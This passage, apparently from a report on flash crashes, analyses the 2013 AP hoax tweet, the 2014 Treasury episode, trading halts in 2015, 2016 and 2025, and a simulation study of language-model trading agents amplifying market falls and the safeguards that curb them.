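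The real fall could also have happened without much of a cascade. If an attack had injured the president, investors might reasonably have expected shares to lose at least 1 percent, so the news alone could explain the size of the drop. Its speed is more suggestive of a cascade. Hunsader said that 20 percent of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, a faster retreat than in 2010. If traders pulled back because of the news, their retreat was also partly a shared response to it, but it would have made each remaining sale move the price further and a cascade easier to start.

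The timing of the recovery might help show whether traders were reacting to the tweet or to the falling price. If they were reacting only to the tweet, the price should have stayed low until they began to doubt it. If many had sold only because the price was falling, it could have begun to rise earlier, as it did in 2010. We can't tell which happened because the published times are too rough to show, to the second, when the first credible denials reached traders.

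My guess is that people started selling because of the tweet and that programs then sped up the fall. The evidence for the cascade is weaker than the evidence for the common response because it rests mostly on Hunsader's reading of the trades.

A week after the hack, the CFTC raised the episode at a meeting of its technology advisers. The agency's chairman, Gary Gensler, told them that people had been planting false information in markets since the 19th century and would still be doing it in 100 years (CFTC, transcript of *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2013). Commissioner Chilton told the same meeting, in a statement titled *Meltdown Moments* (2013), that high-frequency traders had probably made money both as the price fell and as it recovered. He gave no trading data to support this. If he was right, some of these traders must have bought while the price was low, which would have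 helped to end the fall.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

Treasury securities are US government debts that investors trade with each other. Traders usually quote a security's yield, the annual return a buyer would get at the current price. The yield falls when the price rises, because the buyer pays more for the same future payments. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

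At 9:33:19 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year Treasury notes was 2.02 percent. It fell to 1.86 percent by 9:39:39 and was back at 1.99 percent by 9:44:35. The price of a ten-year note therefore rose by nearly 1.5 percent in a little over six minutes and lost most of the gain in the next five, the reverse of the fall and recovery in a flash crash.

A change of 1.5 percent would be unremarkable for most shares, but it is unusual in the Treasury market, the deepest government debt market in the world. The ten-year yield ranged over 37 basis points that day. Its daily range had been wider only three times since 1998, each time after major policy news, such as the coordinated interest rate cuts of October 2008.

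Staff of the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC investigated and published preliminary findings in the *Joint Staff Report* (2015). They had detailed records of orders and trades from the main electronic markets for the securities (the cash market) and for futures on them, and could compare that morning with 16 other days. Their data left out deals between banks and their customers and trading in some related markets, including interest rate options.

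At 8:30 that morning, the government released September's retail sales, which were slightly worse than economists had expected. Based on earlier releases, a surprise of that size should have lowered the ten-year yield by about 2 basis points, but it fell by 11 within 25 minutes. Many investors had borrowed money to bet on rising interest rates, and some were now closing these bets by buying Treasury futures or similar contracts. The staff thought this could help explain the large early reaction, but not a sudden rise and fall in price more than an hour later.

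### Who traded, and how the offers thinned

More than half of the day's trading came from principal trading firms, which trade mainly with their own money and almost entirely through automated programs. Others call many of these firms high-frequency traders, but the staff avoided that term because they found it hard to define precisely. Most of the rest came from bank dealers, which also used automated trading but relied more on people.

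| Share of trading in ten-year notes | Price rising, 9:33 to 9:39 | Price falling, 9:39 to 9:45 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal trading firms, cash market | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Principal trading firms, futures | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Bank dealers, cash market | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| Bank dealers, futures | 14.1% | 24.5% |

Trading volume in these minutes was 6 to 10 times its usual level, yet no type of trader changed its overall holdings much. This resembles 2010, when high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth.

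Between 9:30 and 9:45, waiting orders in ten-year notes came to about 20 percent of their average for that time of day. They had been falling since shortly after the retail sales figures came out, mainly because principal trading firms were leaving fewer orders in the book. During the twelve minutes, these firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered to trade only small amounts. Banks instead moved their offers further from the market price, and for short periods they had few or no offers to sell in the cash market.

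The spread therefore gave little sign of trouble. In the futures market it averaged 1.2 ticks on 15 October, compared with about 1.05 on quiet days, even though anyone buying a large amount would have had to pay much more than the best price. Trading never stopped, and the price did not skip any levels.

During the rise, some of the principal trading firms' programs bought aggressively. Others kept offering to sell, as market makers do, and this probably kept the price from jumping.

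The staff found that most of the aggressive purchases made the buying program's existing position larger. These programs were therefore adding to a bet on higher prices, not reducing their risk as market makers would by replacing what they had just sold. They bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, as we would expect from programs that react to the direction of the price, but the records do not show what information each program was using.

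Some firms also traded with themselves. A firm may run several programs at once, and the exchange may match one program's offer to sell with another's order to buy. Outsiders see a purchase at the seller's price, although nothing has changed hands between firms. On ordinary days, these trades made up 5.6 percent of cash trading in ten-year notes and 2.7 percent of futures trading. While the price was rising on 15 October, they made up 14.9 and 11.5 percent. In the cash market, they accounted for nearly a fifth of the excess of aggressive buying over aggressive selling. Another firm's program could have treated these trades as demand from real investors, but the staff did not establish whether any did, or whether self-trading affected the price.

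### What the investigators could not explain

The staff found no single large order that could have caused the rise. Someone bought 3,000 ten-year futures contracts at 9:33:45, and another order for 2,100 followed at 9:34:07. Each contract covers $100,000 of notes, so the two orders together covered $510 million. Orders of this size were common on other days and usually had little effect on prices. The yield had also begun to fall 26 seconds before the first order. But the orders used up offers that other traders were slow to replace, which probably made the market more fragile.

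Stop-loss orders don't explain the rise either. Few triggered in the futures market, and those that did traded close to their trigger prices. The cash platforms didn't offer them, although a trader's own program could have behaved the same way without showing up in the records.

Around 9:34 a few firms that hardly traded that day cancelled a very large number of orders priced far from the market. The burst of messages briefly slowed the exchange's computers. Some trading programs monitor this delay and change their behaviour when it jumps, so several may have responded at once to the same signal. Late prices may have driven traders away in a similar way in 2010. The staff could not say whether the delay had any effect on the price.

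The reversal is also hard to explain. Traders in the futures market could see only the ten best prices on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the rising price brought some large sell orders in 30-year Treasury futures into view, and the price began to fall at about the same time. Most of these orders never traded, because the price did not get that high. Programs that look for an excess of sellers may have reacted to these orders. But a rising price always brings higher sell orders into view, so the timing could easily be a coincidence.

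There was no fresh news or unusual order, so the most natural explanation for the rest of the move is that traders were reacting to prices and to one another. The staff did not draw this conclusion, and left open what had driven so much trading in such a short time.

The branching ratio, the average number of further trades that each trade directly causes, helps explain how a large move can lack an obvious trigger. At a ratio of 0.5, one trade leads to an average of two in total, including itself. At 0.9 it leads to 10, and at 0.99 to 100. When the ratio is close to 1, an ordinary purchase can occasionally start a very large move, leaving no extraordinary purchase for investigators to find. Nobody has shown that the ratio was this high on 15 October. But trading had grown while the waiting orders had shrunk, so we would expect each trade to have moved the price more and given other programs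 more to react to.

Knight's router would have malfunctioned even if traders had been unable to see prices or one another's orders, so that case isolates malfunction almost completely. People who read the AP tweet would also still have sold, which makes it the best example of a shared signal, though some mutual reaction was probably mixed in. In the Treasury market, it is hard to see why a rush to buy would have started at 9:33 if traders couldn't see prices or orders. That case is the closest of the three to mutual reaction alone, but only because no other cause has been found, and an order or signal missing from the staff's data could change that. Knight could have ended its episode by disconnecting a few servers, and AP could correct a false report, but nobody in the Treasury market had a comparable fault or report to fix.

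## How automatic trading halts performed in 2015, 2016 and 2025

An automatic trading halt stops trading once a price moves too far or too fast, whether or not anyone knows why it moved. That could be useful in a case like the Treasury market in October 2014, where investigators found no fault to fix. People might also have to stop a group of AI agents before understanding what it is doing.

But halts also have drawbacks, because nobody can sell during one and traders elsewhere lose a price they may rely on. In August 2015, US exchanges had automatic halts in place for almost every share. In October 2016, only one of the many markets for sterling had them, and in October 2025, cryptocurrency exchanges had no common halt at all.

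### The rules before and after 2010

The oldest US trading halts cover the whole stock market. Duffy told Congress that when exchanges introduced them in 1988, trading stopped if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was about 12 percent at the time. A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises. After the halts were first triggered in October 1997, the exchanges switched to the percentage levels that still applied in 2010.

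The fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger the automatic trading halts, since only a 20 percent fall would have done so that late in the day. Until January 2008, the CME also limited how far index futures could fall at one time. The first limit was 5 percent, but the CME dropped it to match the stock exchanges. The S&P 500 was down 4.4 percent at 2:40 p.m. on 6 May, so the old limit would probably have applied just as the fastest part of the fall began. It might not have helped much, since people who couldn't sell futures could still have sold shares.

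The exchanges later lowered the market-wide levels and tied them to the S&P 500. A fall of 7 percent from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, but a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day at any hour. The S&P 500 fell by as much as 8.6 percent in the 2010 crash, so the current rule would have stopped the market. The halt would have lasted longer than the steepest part of the fall and much of the recovery.

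A second rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual shares. The SEC approved it on 31 May 2012 in response to the 2010 crash, according to FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*, a page from the body that oversees US brokers. The official site of the LULD Plan gives the example of a $25 share, which works like this:

1. A central system averages the share's trade prices over the last five minutes. Say this average, the reference price, is $25.00.
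2. For a large company, the band runs from 5 percent below the reference price to 5 percent above it, or $23.75 to $26.25. Exchanges may not trade the share outside the band.
3. Sellers cut their prices until the lowest offer to sell is $23.75, the bottom of the band. The share enters a "limit state".
4. If buyers take every offer at $23.75 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel them, normal trading continues.
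5. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share stops trading in it everywhere for five minutes, and can add another five. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

Smaller companies have wider bands. The SEC (2024) lists bands of 10 percent for shares priced above $3 and 20 percent for shares priced between $0.75 and $3.

Because the band follows the average, the rule limits how fast a price can fall more than how far. During a steady fall, the five-minute average roughly equals the price two and a half minutes earlier. So a share that loses 1 percent a minute stays about 2.5 percent below its average, and it could lose 20 percent in 20 minutes without reaching a 5 percent band. It would need to fall about 2 percent a minute to reach it. Under this rule, trading in Accenture in 2010 would have paused at around $38, long before the price reached one cent.

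### Over a thousand halts in one morning

On Monday 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia. *Equity Market Volatility*, a research note by SEC staff, found that more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies hit lows at least 10 percent below Friday's close within the first 15 minutes. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 and had risen back above its opening price by 9:40, according to the note's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

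SPY fell more than 7 percent, but the market-wide halt did not trigger because the official index fell only 5.2 percent. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the index companies it lists. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the others. For example, if half of an index by value has fallen 8 percent and the other half is still counted at Friday's prices, the index is down only 4 percent.

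The halts on individual securities, however, fired 1,278 times, compared with 39 on a typical day. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) give that count in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange, and place 1,061 of the halts in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds like SPY. SEC staff counted 1,058, in 327 products, and stressed that 80 percent of such products had no halt, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many of the halts were repeats, and 79 securities accounted for 552 of the halts.

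Market makers usually keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund is cheaper, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had not opened or had halted, so market makers could neither value the fund reliably nor sell all of its holdings. The Guggenheim Equal Weight S&P 500 fund traded below $50, although the analyst Dave Nadig said in InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* that its holdings had never been worth less than $71. Anyone who sold at $50 received about 30 percent less than the holdings were worth. The fund halted ten times, and for nearly an hour it traded only in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds.

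Market makers also had their own safeguards. Some firms' programs normally looked for price gaps of a few hundredths of a percent between a fund and its holdings. When the gaps were many times larger, the programs probably treated them as data errors and shut down. Other firms reached trading limits that a person had to override before trading could resume. Each shutdown made sense for the firm, but together they removed buyers that the funds needed.

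The risk that an exchange would cancel trades also deterred buyers. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a market maker who buys 100 shares at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the exchange later cancels only the purchase, and the price is now $103, the market maker has to spend $10,300 to replace shares it sold for $9,610. At 9:35, traders did not know that exchanges would end up cancelling very few trades.

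The design of the halts also slowed the recovery. In 2015 the price bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, so a large company's share could fall 10 percent before reaching its limit. At 9:45 the bands narrowed to 5 percent. A share that had dropped from $100 to $90 could then rise only to $94.50 before it risked another halt. More than 60 percent of the day's halts happened when prices were rising, and 88 percent of those happened after the bands had narrowed.

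Some halts happened only because the reference price was wrong. If a security had no opening trade, the system used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell as the first reference price. Suppose a fund is worth $25 but the only offers are to buy at $20 and to sell at $40. The midpoint is $30, and a 10 percent band around it starts at $27, so the rule would block trades at the correct price. The exchanges later switched to the previous day's closing price in such cases. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that this cut the number of pauses by more than 75 percent.

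It is less clear how much of the trouble in funds the halts caused. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the funds' pauses to a surge in trading and a retreat by those who normally supply liquidity. Low liquidity therefore led to halts, even if the halts then reduced liquidity further. Late openings can't explain the trouble in QQQ, a fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, which all opened on time at 9:30. The number of QQQ shares on offer at the best prices was still about 80 percent below July's level, and the fund traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. The New York Stock Exchange had an interest in making this point about late openings, since the late ones were its own, but the QQQ figures support it.

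The bands prevented prices as absurd as the one-cent trades of 2010. Wilson and colleagues judged that the 2015 halts probably reduced volatility somewhat and had worked well when only one share was in trouble. But when hundreds of related securities fell together, each halt also deprived traders of information they needed to trade the others.

### Sterling and the missing futures price

Currencies trade around the clock on dozens of platforms. In 2016, the two main platforms for immediate ("spot") trades between dealers had no automatic halts, but the CME's currency futures did. Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, when only Asian markets were busy, the pound fell almost 9 percent against the dollar in under 40 seconds.

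The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reconstructed the fall from trading records. This timeline, in London time, comes from the BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | The pound is at $1.2600 and heavy selling begins |
| 00:07:11 | The pound reaches $1.2494 |
| 00:07:15 | At about $1.24, the CME pauses sterling futures for 10 seconds |
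| 00:07:29 | Futures reach $1.2217, the lowest price the CME allows |
| 00:07:34 | The pound reaches $1.20 and several platforms run out of buyers |
| 00:07:41 | The pound trades at $1.1491, the low on the Thomson Reuters platform |
| 00:09:29 | The CME halts futures for two minutes |

The pound was back above $1.20 within about 20 seconds of its low, and by 00:20 it had settled about 2.2 percent below its starting price.

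In the flash crash of 7 October 2016, sterling lost only 1.6 percent before the CME paused futures trading, and another 7 percent in the 26 seconds after the pause began. Some automated market makers used futures to help set their own prices and to offset their risk. Between 00:07:15 and 00:11:29, futures could trade without restriction for only about four seconds. The BIS thought this might have worsened the disruption in spot trading, because dealers without a reliable price tend to widen their spreads or leave the market.

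The timing doesn't prove it, however. Spreads in the spot market began to widen at around 00:07:14, about a second before the pause. In the same second that the pause began, the pound also reached $1.24, the price that would trigger the most automatic selling. Dealers who had sold certain options needed to sell more sterling the further it fell, much as portfolio insurers had with shares in 1987. Records from 12 dealers imply that options and customers' orders could have required them to sell up to £3.5 billion during the fall. Only a little over £2 billion changed hands on the CME and Thomson Reuters between 00:05 and 00:15. The BIS concluded that it could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the price fall before it.

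The UK's Financial Conduct Authority later obtained more data. According to its *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, investment banks and other dealers made the fall worse by withdrawing from the market. They may have left because they no longer had a futures price, because the pound was plunging, or both. The Treasury market had no halts and few price gaps during its 2014 episode, which fits the view that halts did harm in sterling. But that episode happened at a busy time of day in a much deeper market.

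Many firms shut off their own systems that night for two to 30 minutes, and often needed a manager's approval to restart them. The pound reached its low 38 seconds after it began to fall. Any firm that shut down before the low was therefore out of the market while buyers were scarcest.

### Forced selling in crypto markets

On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin dropped more than 14 percent from that day's high, to about $104,800, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. ATOM, a much smaller cryptocurrency, briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, one of the largest exchanges.

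Much of the selling came from exchanges closing their customers' positions. Many crypto traders buy mostly with borrowed money. A trader with 10 times leverage puts up $1,000 as margin to control $10,000 of Bitcoin. If Bitcoin falls 10 percent, the trader loses the entire $1,000 margin.

| Leverage | Margin for a $10,000 position | Price fall that uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $2,000 | 20% |
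| 10 times | $1,000 | 10% |
| 20 times | $500 | 5% |
| 50 times | $200 | 2% |

To avoid being left with the loss, the exchange sells a position slightly before its margin runs out. This is called forced liquidation, and it gives each position a threshold price at which a program sells it. A trader who bought Bitcoin at the day's high with more than about seven times leverage would have lost the whole margin by the low, unless they added money in time.

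The owner of a stop-loss order chooses the price and can cancel, but in a forced liquidation the exchange applies its own rule and can act before the owner has time to react. Some exchanges let customers use one pool of margin for all their positions. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains that this makes a whole portfolio depend on its weakest assets. A fall in one small token can use up the margin behind a Bitcoin position and cause the exchange to sell the Bitcoin, even if Bitcoin's price has barely moved.

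If prices fall too fast, the exchange can't sell in time. Suppose the trader with $1,000 of margin has lost $1,500 before the exchange finds a buyer. The missing $500 is owed to someone who bet on a lower price. Exchanges keep an insurance fund to cover such losses, and Binance used about $188 million from its fund, according to *Inside the $19B Flash Crash* in the investors' newsletter insights4vc.

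When the insurance fund isn't enough, the exchange closes the positions of winning traders, which is called auto-deleveraging. In the example, it might close a winning bet of the same size at the price where the loser's margin ran out, so the winner would receive $1,000 instead of $1,500. The losing and winning positions cancel each other out, so the exchange doesn't need a new buyer, and closing the losing position doesn't push the price down further.

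Auto-deleveraging can also cause selling elsewhere. A market maker may own Bitcoin on one exchange and bet against it on another, so that price changes barely affect it. If auto-deleveraging closes the second position, the market maker is exposed to any further fall, and the sensible response may be to sell the Bitcoin. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, warns that this can leave a fully hedged portfolio unhedged and lead to the liquidation of its remaining positions.

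Exchanges liquidated $19 billion to $20 billion of positions in 24 hours, by the usual estimate. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* attributes more than $10 billion to Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on a public blockchain, and about $2.4 billion to Binance. These totals include borrowed money, so at 10 times leverage, $19 billion of positions would represent about $1.9 billion of traders' own money.

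The comparison between exchanges is unreliable because Hyperliquid's liquidations are public, whereas Binance's public data feed reports at most one liquidation per second for each contract. A total built from that feed could miss most liquidations in a crash, so the overall figure is probably too low, though we can't say by how much.

People in the industry also disagree about the cause. Loke's *What Is October 10th?* reports that Star Xu, who runs the exchange OKX, blamed marketing campaigns by his competitor Binance for turning an ordinary fall into a disaster. The tariff announcement gave all traders the same signal and would have lowered prices anyway. But it can't explain why ATOM lost more than 99.9 percent of its price and then recovered, whereas forced selling into an almost empty order book can.

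According to FTI Consulting, some exchanges' interfaces froze that day, and customers could not manage their positions or move money between exchanges. This accidental halt was especially harmful to customers because they could not add margin or cancel orders, while the exchange could still close their positions.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Critics argue that halts can cause the falls they are meant to stop. If the market is down 6 percent and a 7 percent fall would halt trading, someone who planned to sell later that day may sell right away to avoid getting stuck. If enough people do this, their selling causes the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

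In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. The index triggered both halts on the first day of trading under the rule, and again three days later. The second time, it went from 5 to 7 percent down within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule after four days.

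The 5 and 7 percent levels were very close together, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to expect a second that would last the rest of the day. But the market was already falling for other reasons, and an index that is down 5 percent is always more likely than usual to reach 7. To measure the magnet effect, we would need to know how fast the index would have fallen without the rule.

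The prospect of a halt can also scare off buyers. Market makers told the New York Stock Exchange that they had held back on 24 August 2015 partly because the S&P 500 was near the 7 percent trigger. A market maker expects to resell within seconds or minutes, and a halt would have forced it to keep whatever it had just bought. The market makers gave this explanation afterwards and had several other reasons for holding back, but a loss of buyers for this reason would have a similar effect to a rush of sellers.

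Limit Up-Limit Down probably gives traders less reason to rush to sell before a halt. Its pause usually lasts five minutes, and its band moves with the price, so sellers have no fixed price at which they expect trading to stop. Hiding the rule from traders would also weaken this rush, known as the magnet effect, but they then couldn't plan for the halt.

### When a halt only moves the selling

A halt gives buyers time to arrive, which helps if there are willing buyers and if sellers are reacting mainly to the falling price. Both seem to have been true when the CME paused trading for five seconds in 2010. A halt helps much less when there is bad news that persists. US market-wide halts were triggered on four days in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread, and on one of them, 16 March, the S&P 500 still closed about 12 percent down.

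A halt in one market can also make a sell-off worse in another. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, each with buyers for 600 shares a minute, and people want to sell a total of 1,000 a minute. The price holds steady because there are buyers for 1,200. If one exchange halts and all its buyers and sellers move to the other, nothing changes. If only the sellers move, the other exchange has 1,000 shares a minute for sale and buyers for only 600, so the price there falls.

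When trading halts in one market, sellers in a hurry will move to those still open. Market makers are more likely to stay away, because the halt has removed a price they used or a market where they could have resold. The BIS suggested that halts in some markets but not others may have worsened both the August 2015 and sterling episodes. Halting a share on every exchange that trades it solves only part of this problem, because funds, futures and options also depend on its price.

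A cascade can also continue during a halt through traders' debts. If one crypto exchange stops trading while prices fall elsewhere, more of its customers will have run out of margin by the time it reopens, and it will have to sell their positions all at once. A common halt would avoid this only if exchanges also agreed to pause margin calls and forced sales, and to reopen at the same price. On the day of the 2015 halts, even US stock exchanges had no common procedure for reopening, and ICI, the fund industry's trade association, thought this might have added to the volatility.

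A halt that ends before enough buyers have arrived will probably lead to another. After August 2015 one trader told the New York Stock Exchange that the market needed "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt", one that lasts until buyers and sellers roughly match. The exchange favoured extending halts in this way, though it conceded that longer halts in shares could leave funds mispriced more often and for longer. It expected market makers to offer more liquidity once they trusted the reopening price.

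## Language-model and learning agents in simulated markets

Researchers can run a simulated market as often as they like, changing one trader, rule or piece of news each time. They can also fill it with traders that are still rare in real markets, such as agents built on large language models. These agents read prices and news as text and produce a decision. Nobody writes a rule for when such an agent should sell, so its owner can only find out what it does in a falling market by trying it.

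In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) asked three language models to trade in a range of situations, then built a market of hundreds of simulated agents that copied the models' choices. The paper is a preprint and may not yet be peer-reviewed.

### How three models handled 300 shares

The models were gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each model received 108 market snapshots three times. Each snapshot named a company and gave its share price over the last five minutes and the details of a 300-share holding. The model had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold.

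The snapshots combined three companies with nine recent price changes, ranging from a 6 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. The holding was either new or already down 3 percent. Half the snapshots included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw this report, whatever the price had done before, and Luna sold in 77 percent of cases. They nearly always sold the whole holding. The researchers tested only DeepSeek and Luna with different bad news, either a chief executive's resignation or a weaker profit forecast, and the models' behavior changed little.

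Without any news, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large price fall if its holding was losing money, and did so in 89 percent of cases when the price had just dropped 6 percent. Gemini often bought after a fall if its holding was new, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money.

The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, including the 2013 AP tweet about explosions at the White House. They kept the wording but replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President". DeepSeek sold in 99 percent of cases and Gemini in 96 percent. Luna held in 318 of its 324 answers about the AP tweet and a 2023 hoax about an explosion at the Pentagon, and in 307 of those 318 it said the news needed confirmation.

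When the tweet included Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. The story was probably in its training data, which would not help it with a new hoax. All three models, including the otherwise cautious Luna, sold every time they were given a copy of the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value within 16 minutes in 2000.

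These answers show that two models available in 2026 would have sold in response to the AP tweet. They can't settle whether programs that had read the tweet led the selling in 2013, because programs worked differently then.

### How the simulated market works

The market has one asset, which is always worth $100, and runs for an hour in steps of one second. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares a second for every dollar of difference. Sales push the price down, and each share sold can lower it as much as five times as far when the price has been volatile over the past minute. This imitates how liquidity disappeared in 2010.

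If someone sells steadily, the price falls until the value traders are buying as fast as the seller is selling. The fall in dollars is then roughly the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. That simple formula closely matches the simulation for the two sales that Wang and Saxena used as shocks, but not for the agents:

| Who sells | Shares | Time | Shares per second | Fall by the formula | Fall in the simulation |
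|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gradual seller | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| A seller like the one in 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the SEC report | 112,000 | 4 minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

Each agent manages 300 shares for one small investor and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. The interval is based on TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language-model roles discuss each trade. In the researchers' tests, TradingAgents took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision.

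The agents cause a larger fall than the formula predicts, probably because they sell in large blocks. When several 300-share orders happen to arrive together, the price drops suddenly, and the resulting volatility makes the next orders move it further. Other runs support this explanation. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the fake report crashed the market in about nine runs out of ten. It never did so when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, or when volatility had no effect on liquidity.

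### One crash from a headline, another from falling prices

The researchers counted a fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash. They ran each setting 50 times with different random noise. Without agents, the fake SEC report lowered the price by only 0.1 percent. With DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash this often:

| Number of agents | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
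| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The results for Luna and Gemini were within 8 percentage points of these. In one run with 400 agents, nothing happened for four minutes while the agents reached their decisions. The price then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The investors whose agents had sold near the bottom did not recover their losses, which averaged 5.2 percent of their holdings in runs with 400 agents.

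This crash is almost entirely a common response to the report. The DeepSeek agents sell on the report whatever the price, so they would have crashed the market even if none of them could see the price falling.

The shocks without news produced a cascade instead. On its own, the gradual sale lowered the price by 2.6 percent, which the market could absorb. With 300 DeepSeek agents, it turned into a flash crash in 94 percent of runs. The falling price put the agents' holdings into loss, which led some agents to sell, and their sales put other agents' holdings into loss. The larger sale, modelled on the 2010 flash crash, lowered the price by 9.2 percent on its own, by 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents and by 23.7 percent with 800.

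Luna's agents did not amplify either fall because Luna does not trade on price changes alone. It could therefore start a crash after a headline but could not amplify one already under way. Gemini's agents amplified both falls, but it took more of them to do so because they also did some buying as prices fell.

Luna's restrained trading also depended on its instructions. When the researchers gave the agents five different personalities, including a momentum trader that follows the direction of the price, 400 Luna agents deepened the larger fall from 9.2 to 12.7 percent. A regulator would need to know both which models people were using and what instructions they had given them.

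Faster agents made the larger fall worse:

| Time between decisions | Fall with 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 35.9% |

An agent that decides every 240 seconds may get only one chance to sell while the price is falling. Agents that decide every 60 seconds sell earlier, so more of their sales overlap with each other and with the original seller's. The value traders then have less time to absorb the selling.

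### Why the exchange pause never started

Wang and Saxena then added Limit Up-Limit Down, the US rule that pauses trading in a share when its price has stayed for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its five-minute average. The rule never paused trading in 300 runs with the fake report and 200 or 400 agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2 percent.

The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, slowly enough for the five-minute average price to follow the price down. If the price falls from $100 by a steady $2 a minute, it is $92 after four minutes. The average over the past five minutes is then $96.80, so the bottom of a 5 percent band is $91.96, four cents below the price. The selling ends about then, and the price begins to recover. A real fall would be less smooth and might touch the band, but the price would also have to stay there for 15 seconds to trigger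 a trading pause.

The pause did start during the larger sale, about twice per run, and reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3 to 12.9 percent. The rule's designers had in mind trading that can empty an order book in seconds. Language-model agents are slower than that, but still fast enough to cause a crash before most people would understand what was happening.

### Stopping an agent or making it sell

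The researchers tested three safeguards that work outside the language model. A source check lets an agent act on news only if a second source confirms it. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full holding, but leaves it holding its shares. An automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average falls were:

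| Safeguard | Fake report | Gradual sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The source check removes the agents' shared response to false news, but it doesn't stop a cascade, because there the agents are reacting to real prices. The check also has to cover more than the source's name. The hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed originally came from sources such as a hacked news account and a press-release service, so a program that checked only the name would probably have accepted them.

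An ordinary stop-loss order did far more harm than having no safeguard. When agents had to sell at a 3 percent loss instead of just stopping, the price lost more than half its value after 400 of 450 shocks. Agents that bought at similar prices reach a 3 percent loss at about the same time. If 400 of them each sell 300 shares in the same second, those 120,000 shares would push the price down by $48 even at the market's calmest setting.

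Stop-loss orders raise the branching ratio by making each agent's sale more likely to trigger another. An agent that has stopped trading can't respond to a price fall by selling.

But this result depends on which agents stop trading. In the simulation, the agents that reach their loss limits are mostly potential sellers, and the value traders keep buying whatever happens. In August 2015 and in the sterling crash of 2016, some market makers were shut down by their own safeguards when other traders needed them to buy. If language-model agents became market makers, stopping them all at once could make a fall worse.

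The freeze also sometimes stops agents unnecessarily, because their ordinary trades can move the price enough to trigger it. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. A looser trigger reduced these false alarms and still kept each of the three falls within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

### How far the results apply to real markets

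The value traders always know that the asset is worth $100, and they never run out of money or leave. This nearly guarantees that the price will recover, so the simulation can't show whether a real market would. Another test used true news that lowered the asset's value by 8 percent. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price another 10 to 11 percent below the new value, depending on the model.

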